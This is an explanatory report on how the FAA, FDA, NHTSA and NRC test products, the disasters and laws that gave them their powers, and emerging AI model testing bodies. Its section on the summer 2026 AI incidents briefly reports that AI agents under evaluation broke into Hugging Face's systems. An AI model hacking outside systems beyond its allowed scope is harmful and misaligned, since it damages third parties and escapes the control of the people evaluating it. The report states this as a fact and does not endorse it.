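# Government Safety Testing in Aviation, Drugs, Vehicles and Nuclear Power, and What Carries Over to AI Models

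## How four regulators check a product before and after sale

Government safety testing is how a state finds out, itself or through others, whether a product is safe enough to sell and to keep in use. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medicines, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for cars and trucks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for reactors. Congress gave these agencies many of their powers after disasters. Since 2023, several governments have also set up bodies that test artificial intelligence models. Like the older regulators, these bodies have to settle who does the testing, how an outsider gets to see a secret design, who pays, and what happens to a product that fails.

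In all four industries, the company that makes the product runs and pays for most of the tests, and the agency checks the work. The agencies differ in when they check and what they can do then. Officials must accept that an airliner, a new drug or a power reactor is safe enough before it can enter service. A car can go on sale without that approval, and NHTSA tests a sample of cars afterward.

### An airliner

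A new airliner needs three approvals from the FAA. The type certificate covers the design, and the production certificate allows a manufacturer to build copies of it. Each airplane also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely.

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) splits the path to the first two certificates into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the FAA on the proposed aircraft and files an application. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the list of rules the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the day of the application, so the manufacturer does not have to redesign the aircraft each time the FAA amends a rule. An application for an airliner stays valid for five years. If a design has a new feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions,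 extra requirements for that product that aim at the same level of safety. The legal text for this process is Part 21 of the federal aviation rules, available online as the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*.

Next the manufacturer drafts certification plans, which propose how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. FAA staff judge whether each method is technically sound and settle the acceptance criteria. The company therefore designs the tests, but the FAA must agree to the design before the results count.

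Under Part 21 the manufacturer must make every inspection and test necessary to show compliance, and must let the FAA make any inspection and any ground or flight test that the agency needs to reach its own finding. The manufacturer flies the aircraft first, with its own pilot, and sends the FAA a signed report. The FAA then authorizes and oversees the official flight tests. The manufacturer normally may not alter the aircraft between showing that it complies and presenting it to the agency. To show that its systems are reliable, an airliner must fly at least 300 hours if it has a new type of turbine engine, or at least 150 if the engine type is familiar. If the manufacturer's test pilot is unwilling to make a required flight, testing stops until the manufacturer shows that it has corrected the problem.

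The FAA issues the type certificate once it finds that the design meets the rules and that no feature makes the airplane unsafe. It estimates that certifying a wholly new type takes five to nine years. For the production certificate, FAA inspectors audit the factory and its quality system. A company that passes can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each airplane it builds "without further showing" (FAA, *Production Certificates*). A company that has only the type certificate may build for up to six months, while the FAA inspects every aircraft itself. The FAA can also authorize a manufacturer's employees to make official findings on its behalf, which is called delegation.

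Oversight continues after delivery. Once the holder of a type certificate determines that a defect in its product caused a fire, an engine failure or another listed event, it has 24 hours to report the event. The certificate has no fixed expiry date, but the FAA can suspend or revoke it.

### A drug

A drug's sponsor is the company that develops it, runs or pays for its trials and applies for approval. After testing the drug on animals, and before giving it to any person, the sponsor must file an Investigational New Drug application. According to *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research, the application includes animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, the protocols (study plans) for the proposed trials, and data from any earlier use in humans. Because a trial can injure people, the FDA makes its first decision before the trial starts. A team that includes a physician,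 a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist has 30 days to review the application. The FDA can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial, if, for example, the volunteers would face unreasonable risk or the investigators are unqualified. The FDA says that holds are rare and that reviewers more often send comments on how to improve the study.

Trials then run in three phases. Phase 1 lasts several months and tests what dose the body tolerates in 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 adds data on side effects from up to several hundred patients, but it is too small to show whether the drug works. Phase 3 tests whether the drug has a benefit in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. It also supplies most of the safety data, since rare side effects show up only in larger groups. According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs move on after Phase 1, 33% after Phase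 2 and 25 to 30% after Phase 3, so six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. Most of the filtering happens in the sponsors' own trials, before the FDA receives a marketing application.

The sponsor writes the trial protocols. It can ask the FDA for advice at any point, and often does so at the end of Phase 2, before the large trials begin. It does not have to follow the advice, but ignoring the FDA's statisticians is a commercial risk, because they may find the trial unconvincing after the sponsor has spent years on it.

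To sell the drug, the sponsor files a New Drug Application. The FDA has traditionally expected results from two large controlled trials. Along with its summary of the trials, the sponsor submits patient-level data, the record of each participant, so that agency staff can recompute the results. The sponsor also pays a user fee that helps fund the review. FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review the data and the proposed labeling, and the agency approves the drug or declines to. After approval, the sponsor sends periodic safety updates, and some drugs go into Phase 4 studies with several thousand patients. The FDA can withdraw an approval if the later evidence is bad enough.

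### A car

No federal agency has to approve the safety of a new car model before it goes on sale in the United States. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover areas such as brakes, tires, roof strength and the protection of occupants in a crash. By law, each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. Under a system called self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets every applicable standard and attaches a label to the vehicle. It must exercise "reasonable care" in making this declaration. Many other countries, including members of the European Union, use type approval instead, in which an authority approves a model before anyone can sell it. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) states that the agency issues no such approvals. A manufacturer has until 30 days after production begins to identify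 itself to NHTSA and describe what it makes.

The government tests vehicles after they go on sale. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, which its Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance last revised in 2013, describes the process. Each year the office selects vehicles and items of equipment, and independent laboratories test them under contract. The office buys the vehicles from dealers through competitive bids, so that it tests cars a customer could have bought. The program has run since 1968. For each standard, the office gives the laboratories a step-by-step procedure, which manufacturers can also use for their own tests. It advises manufacturers to test more stringently than the procedure requires and warns that passing does not guarantee compliance, because the procedure can be less strict than the standard itself.

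When a car appears to fail a test, NHTSA opens an investigation. The manufacturer's engineers can examine the car, the detailed results and the calibration of the instruments, and can question the laboratory's staff. If NHTSA's engineers still see a strong sign of noncompliance, the agency can write to the company indicating that it should start a recall. In a recall, the manufacturer notifies owners and dealers and remedies the fault, usually at no charge. If the company declines, a slower process follows, with an initial decision of noncompliance, a public hearing and a final decision by the head of the agency. Manufacturers must also notify NHTSA of safety defects they find themselves.

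The weakness of self-certification is that some buyers will be driving a noncompliant car before anyone outside the company has tested one. NHTSA will never test most models against most standards. Self-certification works to the extent that the prospect of a recall makes companies careful before they sell a car.

### A reactor

Reactors are few and large, and each is built on a particular site, so the NRC licenses individual plants as well as certifying designs. A reactor designer can ask the NRC to certify a standard design in advance. A power company can then cite that design when it applies for a license for its site, so the same engineering questions don't have to be argued twice. Under the older of the NRC's two main routes, the power company gets a construction permit and later an operating license. Under the newer route, it can get a combined license for both, subject to a further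 check before operation. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, so parts of this process may change.

The central document is the safety analysis report, in which the applicant describes the plant, the accidents it must survive, and the calculations and experiments showing that it would. Nobody can break the main coolant pipe of a finished power station to test the emergency cooling, so vendors test components and scaled-down cooling systems, compare the results with computer models, and use the models to predict how the full-size plant would behave. NRC staff question the applicant in writing, audit the records behind the report, and sometimes run or commission a confirmatory test, which is their own test or calculation to check the company's result. This last step is more important for reactors than for cars because NRC staff depend on the company's models,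 whereas a laboratory can crash a car.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects a plant throughout construction. A combined license lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with its acceptance criteria. The power company performs them, and the NRC must find that the plant meets the criteria before the company may load fuel. Inspectors remain at the plant once it is running, and the NRC can order a shutdown or modify, suspend or revoke the license. The company pays for the tests and for much of the NRC's review, which the agency bills by the hour.

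### The four side by side

Of the four regulators, NHTSA has the least power before sale and writes the most exact tests. Manufacturers certify their own cars, so they need to know precisely what a car must do, and NHTSA can prove a violation only against an objective standard. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, so it can let sponsors design their own trials and then judge the evidence they submit. The FAA and the NRC fall between the two, as they publish rules but negotiate with each applicant over how it will show that it meets them.

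| | Airliner (FAA) | Drug (FDA) | Car (NHTSA) | Reactor (NRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Official approval before sale or use** | Type, production and airworthiness certificates | Clearance to start trials, then approval of the New Drug Application | None for safety; the maker certifies its own product | Construction permit and operating license, or a combined license; design certification is optional |
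| **Who designs the test** | Manufacturer proposes, FAA agrees | Sponsor, with FDA advice if it wants it | NHTSA, through its standards and laboratory procedures | Vendor or applicant; NRC reviews the method |
| **Who runs it** | Manufacturer; FAA oversees official flight tests and can make its own | Sponsor, through clinical investigators | Manufacturer before sale; NHTSA's contract laboratories after sale | Vendor and applicant; NRC runs or commissions some confirmatory tests |
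| **Who pays** | Manufacturer for the tests; Congress funds FAA staff | Sponsor for the trials, plus a user fee; Congress funds the rest of the review | Manufacturer for its own tests; NHTSA for the cars it buys and the laboratories | Applicant, including hourly charges for NRC reviewers |
| **Who sees the raw results** | Manufacturer, including employees with delegated authority; FAA through test reports and its own inspections | Sponsor and FDA, down to patient-level data | Manufacturer alone before sale; NHTSA, its laboratory and the manufacturer for the sample tests | Vendor and applicant; NRC through audits and inspections |
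| **Who can stop it before sale or use** | FAA, by withholding a certificate | FDA, by a clinical hold or by refusing approval | No safety regulator | NRC, by refusing a license or permission to load fuel |
| **Who can stop it afterwards** | FAA, by suspending or revoking certificates | FDA, by withdrawing approval | NHTSA, by ordering a recall | NRC, by ordering a shutdown or revoking the license |

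### The bodies that test AI models

The American body for testing AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It took its present name in autumn 2026. It works through voluntary agreements (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that dates from 2023, also tests models by agreement with their developers. Much of this testing is pre-deployment, meaning that it takes place before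 the developer releases the model. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", selected organizations that get the model early. The 30 days are therefore counted back from that limited release, which may come well before the public one. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. The order provides no new money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also expressly creates no mandatory license or preclearance, so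 under its terms a developer can decline the review or release a model that did badly in it. But the administration has other means of restricting models, and that summer it used an export-control order to shut down the frontier models of the developer Anthropic for nineteen days. The policy consultant De Mooy cites the shutdown in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026), arguing for published criteria and a fixed limit on how long a review can last.

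## Winning the legal power to test: disasters and the laws that followed

The American and British bodies that test AI models do so by agreement, and neither has a statute that compels developers to hand over their models. The FAA, the FDA, NHTSA and the NRC have statutory powers, which are commonly explained as a response to deaths. That explanation fits the drug laws best, though legislators were already working on a bill before the deaths. Congress gave the government its powers to certify aircraft and license reactors without any single disaster prompting it.

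### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug act

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let officials act against adulterated or mislabeled drugs already on sale, but new drugs did not need approval. Sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, worked well as a tablet or powder. That June a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. The laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and the company sent out 633 shipments.

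The drug killed more than 100 people in 15 states that September and October, according to Ballentine's FDA-published history, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981). *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, in The Scientist, puts the toll at 71 adults and 34 children. A few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

The FDA put nearly its whole field force of 239 inspectors and chemists on the search and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. It could seize the product only because the label was false. "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal authority to take it back.

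Congress had by then spent four years arguing over a replacement for the 1906 law. The fullest account is *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* by David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the original bill and admitted to being "a biased judge". Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced that bill in June 1933, and according to Cavers, the food, drug and publishing trades fought it clause by clause. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a product in many places at once. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep control of advertising. Apple growers wanted courts to be able to overrule the limits on insecticide residue. The Senate passed a version in March 1937, but the House had not acted when the deaths began.

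None of these versions required a company to get clearance before selling a drug. The drafters' task was to strengthen the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations once drugs were on sale. Cavers believed licensing would have protected consumers far better, but Congress would never have accepted it. He thought it "quite possible" that the elixir would have killed people even if one of the earlier bills had been law, though the FDA would have had firmer grounds for seizing it.

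After the deaths, Copeland introduced a short separate bill. It barred from interstate commerce any drug not generally recognized as safe, unless the seller held an official finding that it was "not unsafe for use". The Senate passed it without debate. A fuller version by Representative Virgil Chapman went into the main bill, which President Roosevelt signed on June 25, 1938. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety and could start selling it if the agency did not object within 60 days. Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, describes how this changed the FDA from a policing agency that mainly confiscated bad drugs to one that oversees the evaluation of new ones. The elixir deaths thus led Congress to add to a four-year-old bill a power that its drafters had thought out of reach.

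### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Companies sold the sedative thalidomide widely in Europe and Australia in the late 1950s. More than 10,000 babies, mainly there, were born with severe deformities after their mothers took it, according to the Cato Institute (2024). The drug never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept asking the applicant for more evidence of safety. Ballentine credits the 1938 act with sparing the country.

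The American applicant had nonetheless supplied the drug to more than a thousand doctors for trials, and some of their patients were pregnant. The 1938 act exempted drugs shipped to "qualified" investigators, and an older Cato Institute article describes the resulting tests, including those on people, as practically unsupervised by the FDA or anyone else. The act also covered only safety, though the FDA informally weighed a drug's benefits, since a strict reading of "safety" would have forced it to ban drugs as valuable as insulin, as Commissioner George Larrick testified in 1964.

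The Kefauver-Harris amendments of October 1962 closed both gaps. Sponsors now had to show that a drug worked, and the FDA gained control over trials in people. As in 1938, the bill was already pending. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices.

Critics at the Cato Institute argue that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent the birth defects caused by thalidomide, and that it has since caused more deaths by reducing the number of useful drugs. They have a point about the proof of effectiveness, which would not have kept thalidomide off the market because the drug did work as a sedative. Their argument is weaker for the rules on trials, because American women got the drug through trials. It is much harder to establish how many deaths the law has caused, since that depends on which drugs companies would have developed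 under the old rules. Reformers did use the public alarm over thalidomide to pass a measure they had designed largely to address a different problem.

### The Grand Canyon collision and the 1958 aviation act

On June 30, 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 collided at 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard the two planes. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* calls the accident "a major factor" in the agency's creation two years later.

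The gap was in uncontrolled airspace, where, according to CBS News, pilots alone were responsible for avoiding other aircraft. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated accidents, concluded that the two crews had not seen each other. Time cites a count of 127 midair collisions in the United States between 1948 and 1955, 30 of them involving airliners. These collisions killed 226 people, and the toll was that low partly because many of the aircraft were slow. By 1955, controllers already worried that faster aircraft would make collisions deadlier.

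The government had begun planning before the Grand Canyon collision. *Air Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, records that President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to study aviation facilities in February 1956, more than four months before the collision, and that several other study groups had preceded him. In May 1957 Curtis proposed an independent aviation agency, to start work by 1959. Two collisions between military and civil aircraft followed in the spring of 1958, and Congress then moved quickly. Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on August 23, and the new agency opened on December 31, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. The agency took charge of airspace for both civil and military flights and took over the certification of aircraft, a power the government had held since the 1920s.

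Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico died in an airliner crash in 1935, and Copeland, who was also steering the drug bill, led the Senate inquiry. His committee blamed the Bureau of Air Commerce for poor management and too little money for navigation aids. Origins' *Aviation Disasters that Improved Safety* credits the committee's report with a large role in the 1938 law that reorganized aviation regulation.

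### Road deaths and the 1966 vehicle act

Cars killed far more Americans than elixirs or airliners did, but only a few at a time, and no single crash forced Congress to act. Road deaths rose from about 36,000 in 1960 to about 47,000 in 1965. The lawyer Ralph Nader brought the issue to the public with his book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which accused manufacturers of neglecting safety in the design of their cars. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologized to a Senate subcommittee. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September.

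Until then, no federal safety standards had applied to cars in general. The act gave the government power to set standards for every new vehicle, test vehicles against them and take action against companies that broke them. Congress made manufacturers responsible for certifying their own cars and did not give the new agency power to approve cars before sale, as the FDA did with drugs. The act also required the government to issue the first standards by January 31, 1967, and to base them on existing ones.

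That deadline would have made little sense under an approval system, because no federal office in 1966 had enough engineers to judge every manufacturer's models, which changed each year. Drugs and cars also posed different kinds of hazard. A list of banned ingredients might have missed the next poisonous solvent, so the government had to look at each new drug. Engineers already knew how people died in cars, so officials could write rules for seat belts, door latches and steering columns that applied to every car. The drawback was that the government had no say before a car was sold.

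### The 1926 and 1954 acts, which followed no disaster

The power to approve aircraft comes from the Air Commerce Act, which President Coolidge signed in May 1926. Brookings (2016) calls it a "regulatory partnership" with the airline industry. Early flying was dangerous, and aviation companies themselves asked for federal rules because they did not expect passengers and investors to trust airplanes without them. The act let the Commerce Department license pilots, certify aircraft and set traffic rules. The department issued the first type certificate, for a small biplane, in March 1927.

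Drug companies took the opposite view in the 1930s, probably because they already had reputations. Cavers observed that most food and drug firms depended on customer goodwill built through years of costly advertising. They had little to gain from a government test. The early aviation companies had few customers to lose, and a certificate could bring them more.

A 1946 law had reserved nuclear reactors for the federal government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run them with a license from the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress could require licenses before the country had any commercial nuclear plants, or accidents at them, because companies needed its permission to enter the business. The commission also had to promote nuclear power, which conflicted with its licensing role, so Congress broke it up in 1974.

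The two laws suggest that governments can also win a testing mandate by offering firms something they want in exchange. The offer has to come early, before firms have free access to the market. The drug industry already had that access by 1938, and it took a mass poisoning to make companies ask permission.

### What Three Mile Island added

The worst accident in American commercial nuclear power happened 25 years after the Atomic Energy Act. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a series of equipment failures, design problems and operator errors. The accident killed nobody and released very little radiation. Public support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57% the month before to 46% a month after, and opposition rose from 30% to 45%.

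The NRC already had the power to license reactors and shut them down, so Congress did not need to create it. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn, 2007) reports how the House voted on further measures. Members voted 350 to 10 for another $5 million to train the NRC's on-site inspectors, and 217 to 161 to require the agency to report which operating reactors met specific safety regulations. They voted 235 to 147 against barring new operating licenses in states without an approved evacuation plan, and 254 to 135 against a six-month moratorium on new construction permits. Kahn also records that the NRC required plants to notify it of events immediately and began to staff an operations center around the clock. The accident led to closer inspection and more information, but the NRC's licensing power stayed much the same.

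### Do disasters create mandates?

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007), a study of the 1938 drug act, calls the standard account of how disasters lead to regulation the "tragedy narrative". In this account, a dramatic event shows the public what an unregulated market can do, and the outcry pushes elected officials to regulate. A competing account, capture theory, holds that regulation tends to serve the industry it covers. Carpenter and Sin complained that scholars repeat the tragedy narrative so often that it "remains virtually unexamined" (quoted in Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017, *Recalibrating risk*).

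That act only partly fits the narrative. Its timing and its new-drug clause suggest that the deaths mattered, but evidence of a general public outcry is harder to find. Cavers counted only one front-page mention of the bill in the *New York Times* over five years, and it concerned a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the bill became law, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask about the bill's progress.

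The pressure for a stronger law came from a smaller group. National women's organizations had campaigned for the bill for years, and the FDA had toured an exhibit of dangerous products that a reporter named the "American Chamber of Horrors". The historical essay in FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th Anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* leaves open whether the law could have passed without such support. According to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, the Secretary of Agriculture sent Congress a report after the deaths that presented them as avoidable and as a reason to change the law. People who already wanted a stronger law could therefore explain the disaster to Congress.

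Many harms led to no new law. Before the elixir, a drug called dinitrophenol had blinded and killed people, and cinchophen, a common remedy for rheumatism, had caused fatal liver damage. FDA Commissioner Walter Campbell cited both in 1937 as evidence that the law was inadequate, but Congress had not changed it in response to either. The elixir deaths were probably harder to ignore because they happened within weeks, included many children, and all traced back to one product. Balleisen and colleagues suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy also led to little regulatory change. They also point out that Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 without a preceding crisis. Their book can't show how often disasters lead to laws, because they mostly chose cases in which regulation had followed.

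Kahn's study comes closer to a test. He compared how members of the House voted on environmental bills tied to five disasters, from Love Canal and Three Mile Island to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, with how they voted on other environmental bills. On average they were less likely to support the bills tied to a disaster, though liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to do the opposite. This counts against the idea that a disaster is enough by itself to pass a bill, but it does not show that disasters make laws less likely. As Kahn acknowledges, sponsors may propose tougher bills after a disaster, and those bills would lose votes because they are tougher. His data also came from votes that an environmental group had picked as important, which left out the 350 to 10 vote on inspector training.

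Where people die also affects how the government responds. Lutte and Bowen examined the FAA's rulemaking, inspections and enforcement before and after six airline disasters. The agency's activity rose after accidents in the United States and fell after accidents abroad. Thalidomide is an exception, since most of the victims lived overseas, but the drug had reached American patients and an application to sell it in the United States was pending.

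On this evidence, a disaster mostly affects when a law passes, and sometimes how strong it is. Copeland and Kefauver already had bills, and Eisenhower already had Curtis's plan. Officials who want the power to test would do well to have a bill drafted in advance, including any clause they expect legislators to remove.

### The AI incidents of summer 2026

By the start of December, Congress had not passed a binding law in response to the AI incidents of summer 2026. In the best known, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The broadest pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, dates from June, before the Hugging Face attack.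 It would require independent audits and incident reports and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", but developers would not need approval before release. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without its Republican co-author. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify models. Democrats take control of both chambers in January with President Trump still in office, and Crowell & Moring call the scope and timing of any law uncertain. It is also still early, since the 1938 act came about eight months after the first elixir deaths and the 1958 act more than two years after the Grand Canyon collision.

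## Separating the regulator from the promoter

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to build up the industry and to protect the public from it. The AEC also ran the nuclear weapons program. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Nuclear Regulatory Commission historians Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that these duties "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency. The AEC put weapons and promotion first, and people gradually stopped trusting what it said about safety.

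### The Atomic Energy Commission's double duty

Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) thought safety and promotion were compatible. They knew that one bad accident could set the industry back for years, but they also feared that strict rules would frighten off investors. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The next year a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie. The AEC granted the construction permit even though its panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had reservations about the design.

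The conflict became more serious in the late 1960s. Utilities ordered 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967, many of them several times larger than any then running. Engineers had counted on the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, to hold in the radioactivity if the core melted. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core could breach the containment, so safety now depended heavily on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water if a main pipe breaks. The AEC had done little to test such systems, and it moved money from that research to the breeder reactor, which the AEC's chairman called "a priority national goal".

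### The core-cooling hearings

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's test station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated the model electrically, let its cooling water escape and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in design as well as size, so the test did not prove that a real system would fail. But computer programs had not predicted this result, and the AEC relied on such programs to judge whether reactors were safe.

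The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and at first withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued "interim acceptance criteria" for emergency cooling, hoping to settle the matter before it delayed licensing. Every reactor in operation or awaiting a license could meet them, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter written soon after the events that sides with the AEC's critics. Walker and Wellock add that some plants would have had to run at lower power.

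The main challengers were the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT, and especially Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Dan Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties. In November 1971 they visited the AEC's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and were surprised to find that its reactor safety experts mostly agreed with them. Experiments there had shown that fuel rods swelled and ruptured at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the peak that the interim criteria allowed. The AEC had cancelled funding for those experiments in June, the month it issued the criteria. Oak Ridge's director of nuclear safety research had protested that "no one really knows" what a core would do after losing its coolant.

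Local licensing boards were also starting to question the criteria, so the AEC called one national hearing on the issue for all plants. It opened in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. Under threat of a lawsuit, the AEC released internal memos that showed how much its staff disagreed. Weeks before the criteria came out, Morris Rosen, who led the branch that assessed reactor systems, and his deputy Robert Colmar had written that the computer results were too uncertain to be "a clear basis for licensing". Rosen lost that job in January 1972 and moved to an advisory post.

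Norman Lauben, a member of the task force that wrote the criteria, testified that he could not personally support them. If one variable in the calculations was off by 20%, which other witnesses said was within the error of measurement, a cooling system that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. The task force's chairman defended the criteria, then conceded that Lauben understood the point better than he did. An Oak Ridge metallurgist, P. L. Rittenhouse, said that many colleagues shared his doubts. When the lawyers asked him to back this up, he read out 28 names.

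Milton Shaw's division at the AEC both developed the breeder reactor and controlled research on the safety of ordinary reactors. His office reviewed the Idaho laboratory's reports before publication. Curtis Haire, who managed nuclear safety work for the laboratory's contractor, testified that his staff had been made to cut nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real cooling systems. Shaw accepted the word "censoring" and said that reports should be factual, not speculative. Haire thought the aim was to avoid public questions about safety. Haire later lost his post, though his employer denied it was a reprisal.

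The suppression was not uniform. The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, phoned the director of Oak Ridge to ask that its witnesses speak "fully and without reservation". Walker and Wellock also write that the regulatory staff took the Idaho tests seriously and made cautious assumptions when reviewing plants. The hearings did not show that the reactors were unsafe, but they did show that the people who knew the subject best had doubts, and that officials with a reactor program to defend had kept those doubts from the public.

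Before the hearings ended, the AEC told local boards to set the cooling question aside and proceed with licensing 17 plants. It issued the final rule in December 1973, largely adopting the changes its staff had proposed. Kendall had called those proposals mostly "cosmetic", while Walker and Wellock call the revisions small but important. Larger reactor tests came later in the decade.

### The split of 1974

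Dixy Lee Ray, who succeeded Schlesinger as chairman in 1973, took safety research on ordinary reactors away from Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned a few weeks later. The same five commissioners still oversaw both promotion and regulation. Critics of nuclear power had long compared this arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, but it was the Arab oil embargo that prompted Congress to act. President Nixon and opponents of nuclear power both wanted a separate licensing agency, Nixon because he expected it to approve plants faster and the opponents because they expected it to be stricter.

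The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and divided its work between two agencies. The NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over reactor development and weapons. The latter became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC's staff did much the same work as before, but officials responsible for building reactors could no longer overrule them.

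### The FAA in 1996 and Japan in 2012

Congress changed much less at the FAA. The 1958 act had told the agency to promote civil aviation as well as regulate its safety. On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. An internal FAA report that February had suggested recertifying the airline, but the agency had not done so. The Transportation Secretary asked Congress to make safety the FAA's sole mission, and that October Congress removed the "dual mandate" from the law and made safety the agency's highest priority.

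The amendment moved no staff and created no new agency. The legislators who settled its final text wrote that they were responding to a public perception of conflict and did not intend to change how the FAA was organized or what it did. The law still requires the FAA administrator to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The change gave officials who wanted to be strict a better legal argument, but it did little about the pressures on other officials.

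From 2001, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated reactors from inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was also responsible for expanding nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office was supposed to check the agency's work, but it did not order plants to make changes. In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An inquiry by the Japanese parliament blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, and found that the regulator and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at the site.

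Japan abolished both bodies and opened the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five members with parliament's consent, and it is attached to the Ministry of the Environment, which does not promote reactors. Most of its first staff came from the old agency, so the law also restricted their return to ministries that promote nuclear power. Without that restriction, even staff in a separate agency would hesitate to offend a ministry where they expected to work next.

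### Choices in designing an independent regulator

The FAA, the FDA and NHTSA each have a single head and sit inside a cabinet department. The NRC has five commissioners and belongs to no department. A single head can decide quickly, and everyone knows whom to blame. A commission is harder for one president to replace all at once, and a member who loses a vote can explain their dissent in public. But a commission works badly when seats are empty. The NRC needs three members to act, and according to Utility Dive, an analysis by the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute found a full commission nearly twice as efficient as one of three. Having several heads is also little help if the law tells all of them to promote the product, as it did at the AEC, whose five commissioners approved the interim criteria within weeks.

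NRC commissioners serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Under *42 USC 5841*, the president may remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The president can replace the chair more easily, by designating another commissioner for the role. The FAA administrator also has a five-year term, but the law sets no such limits on removal.

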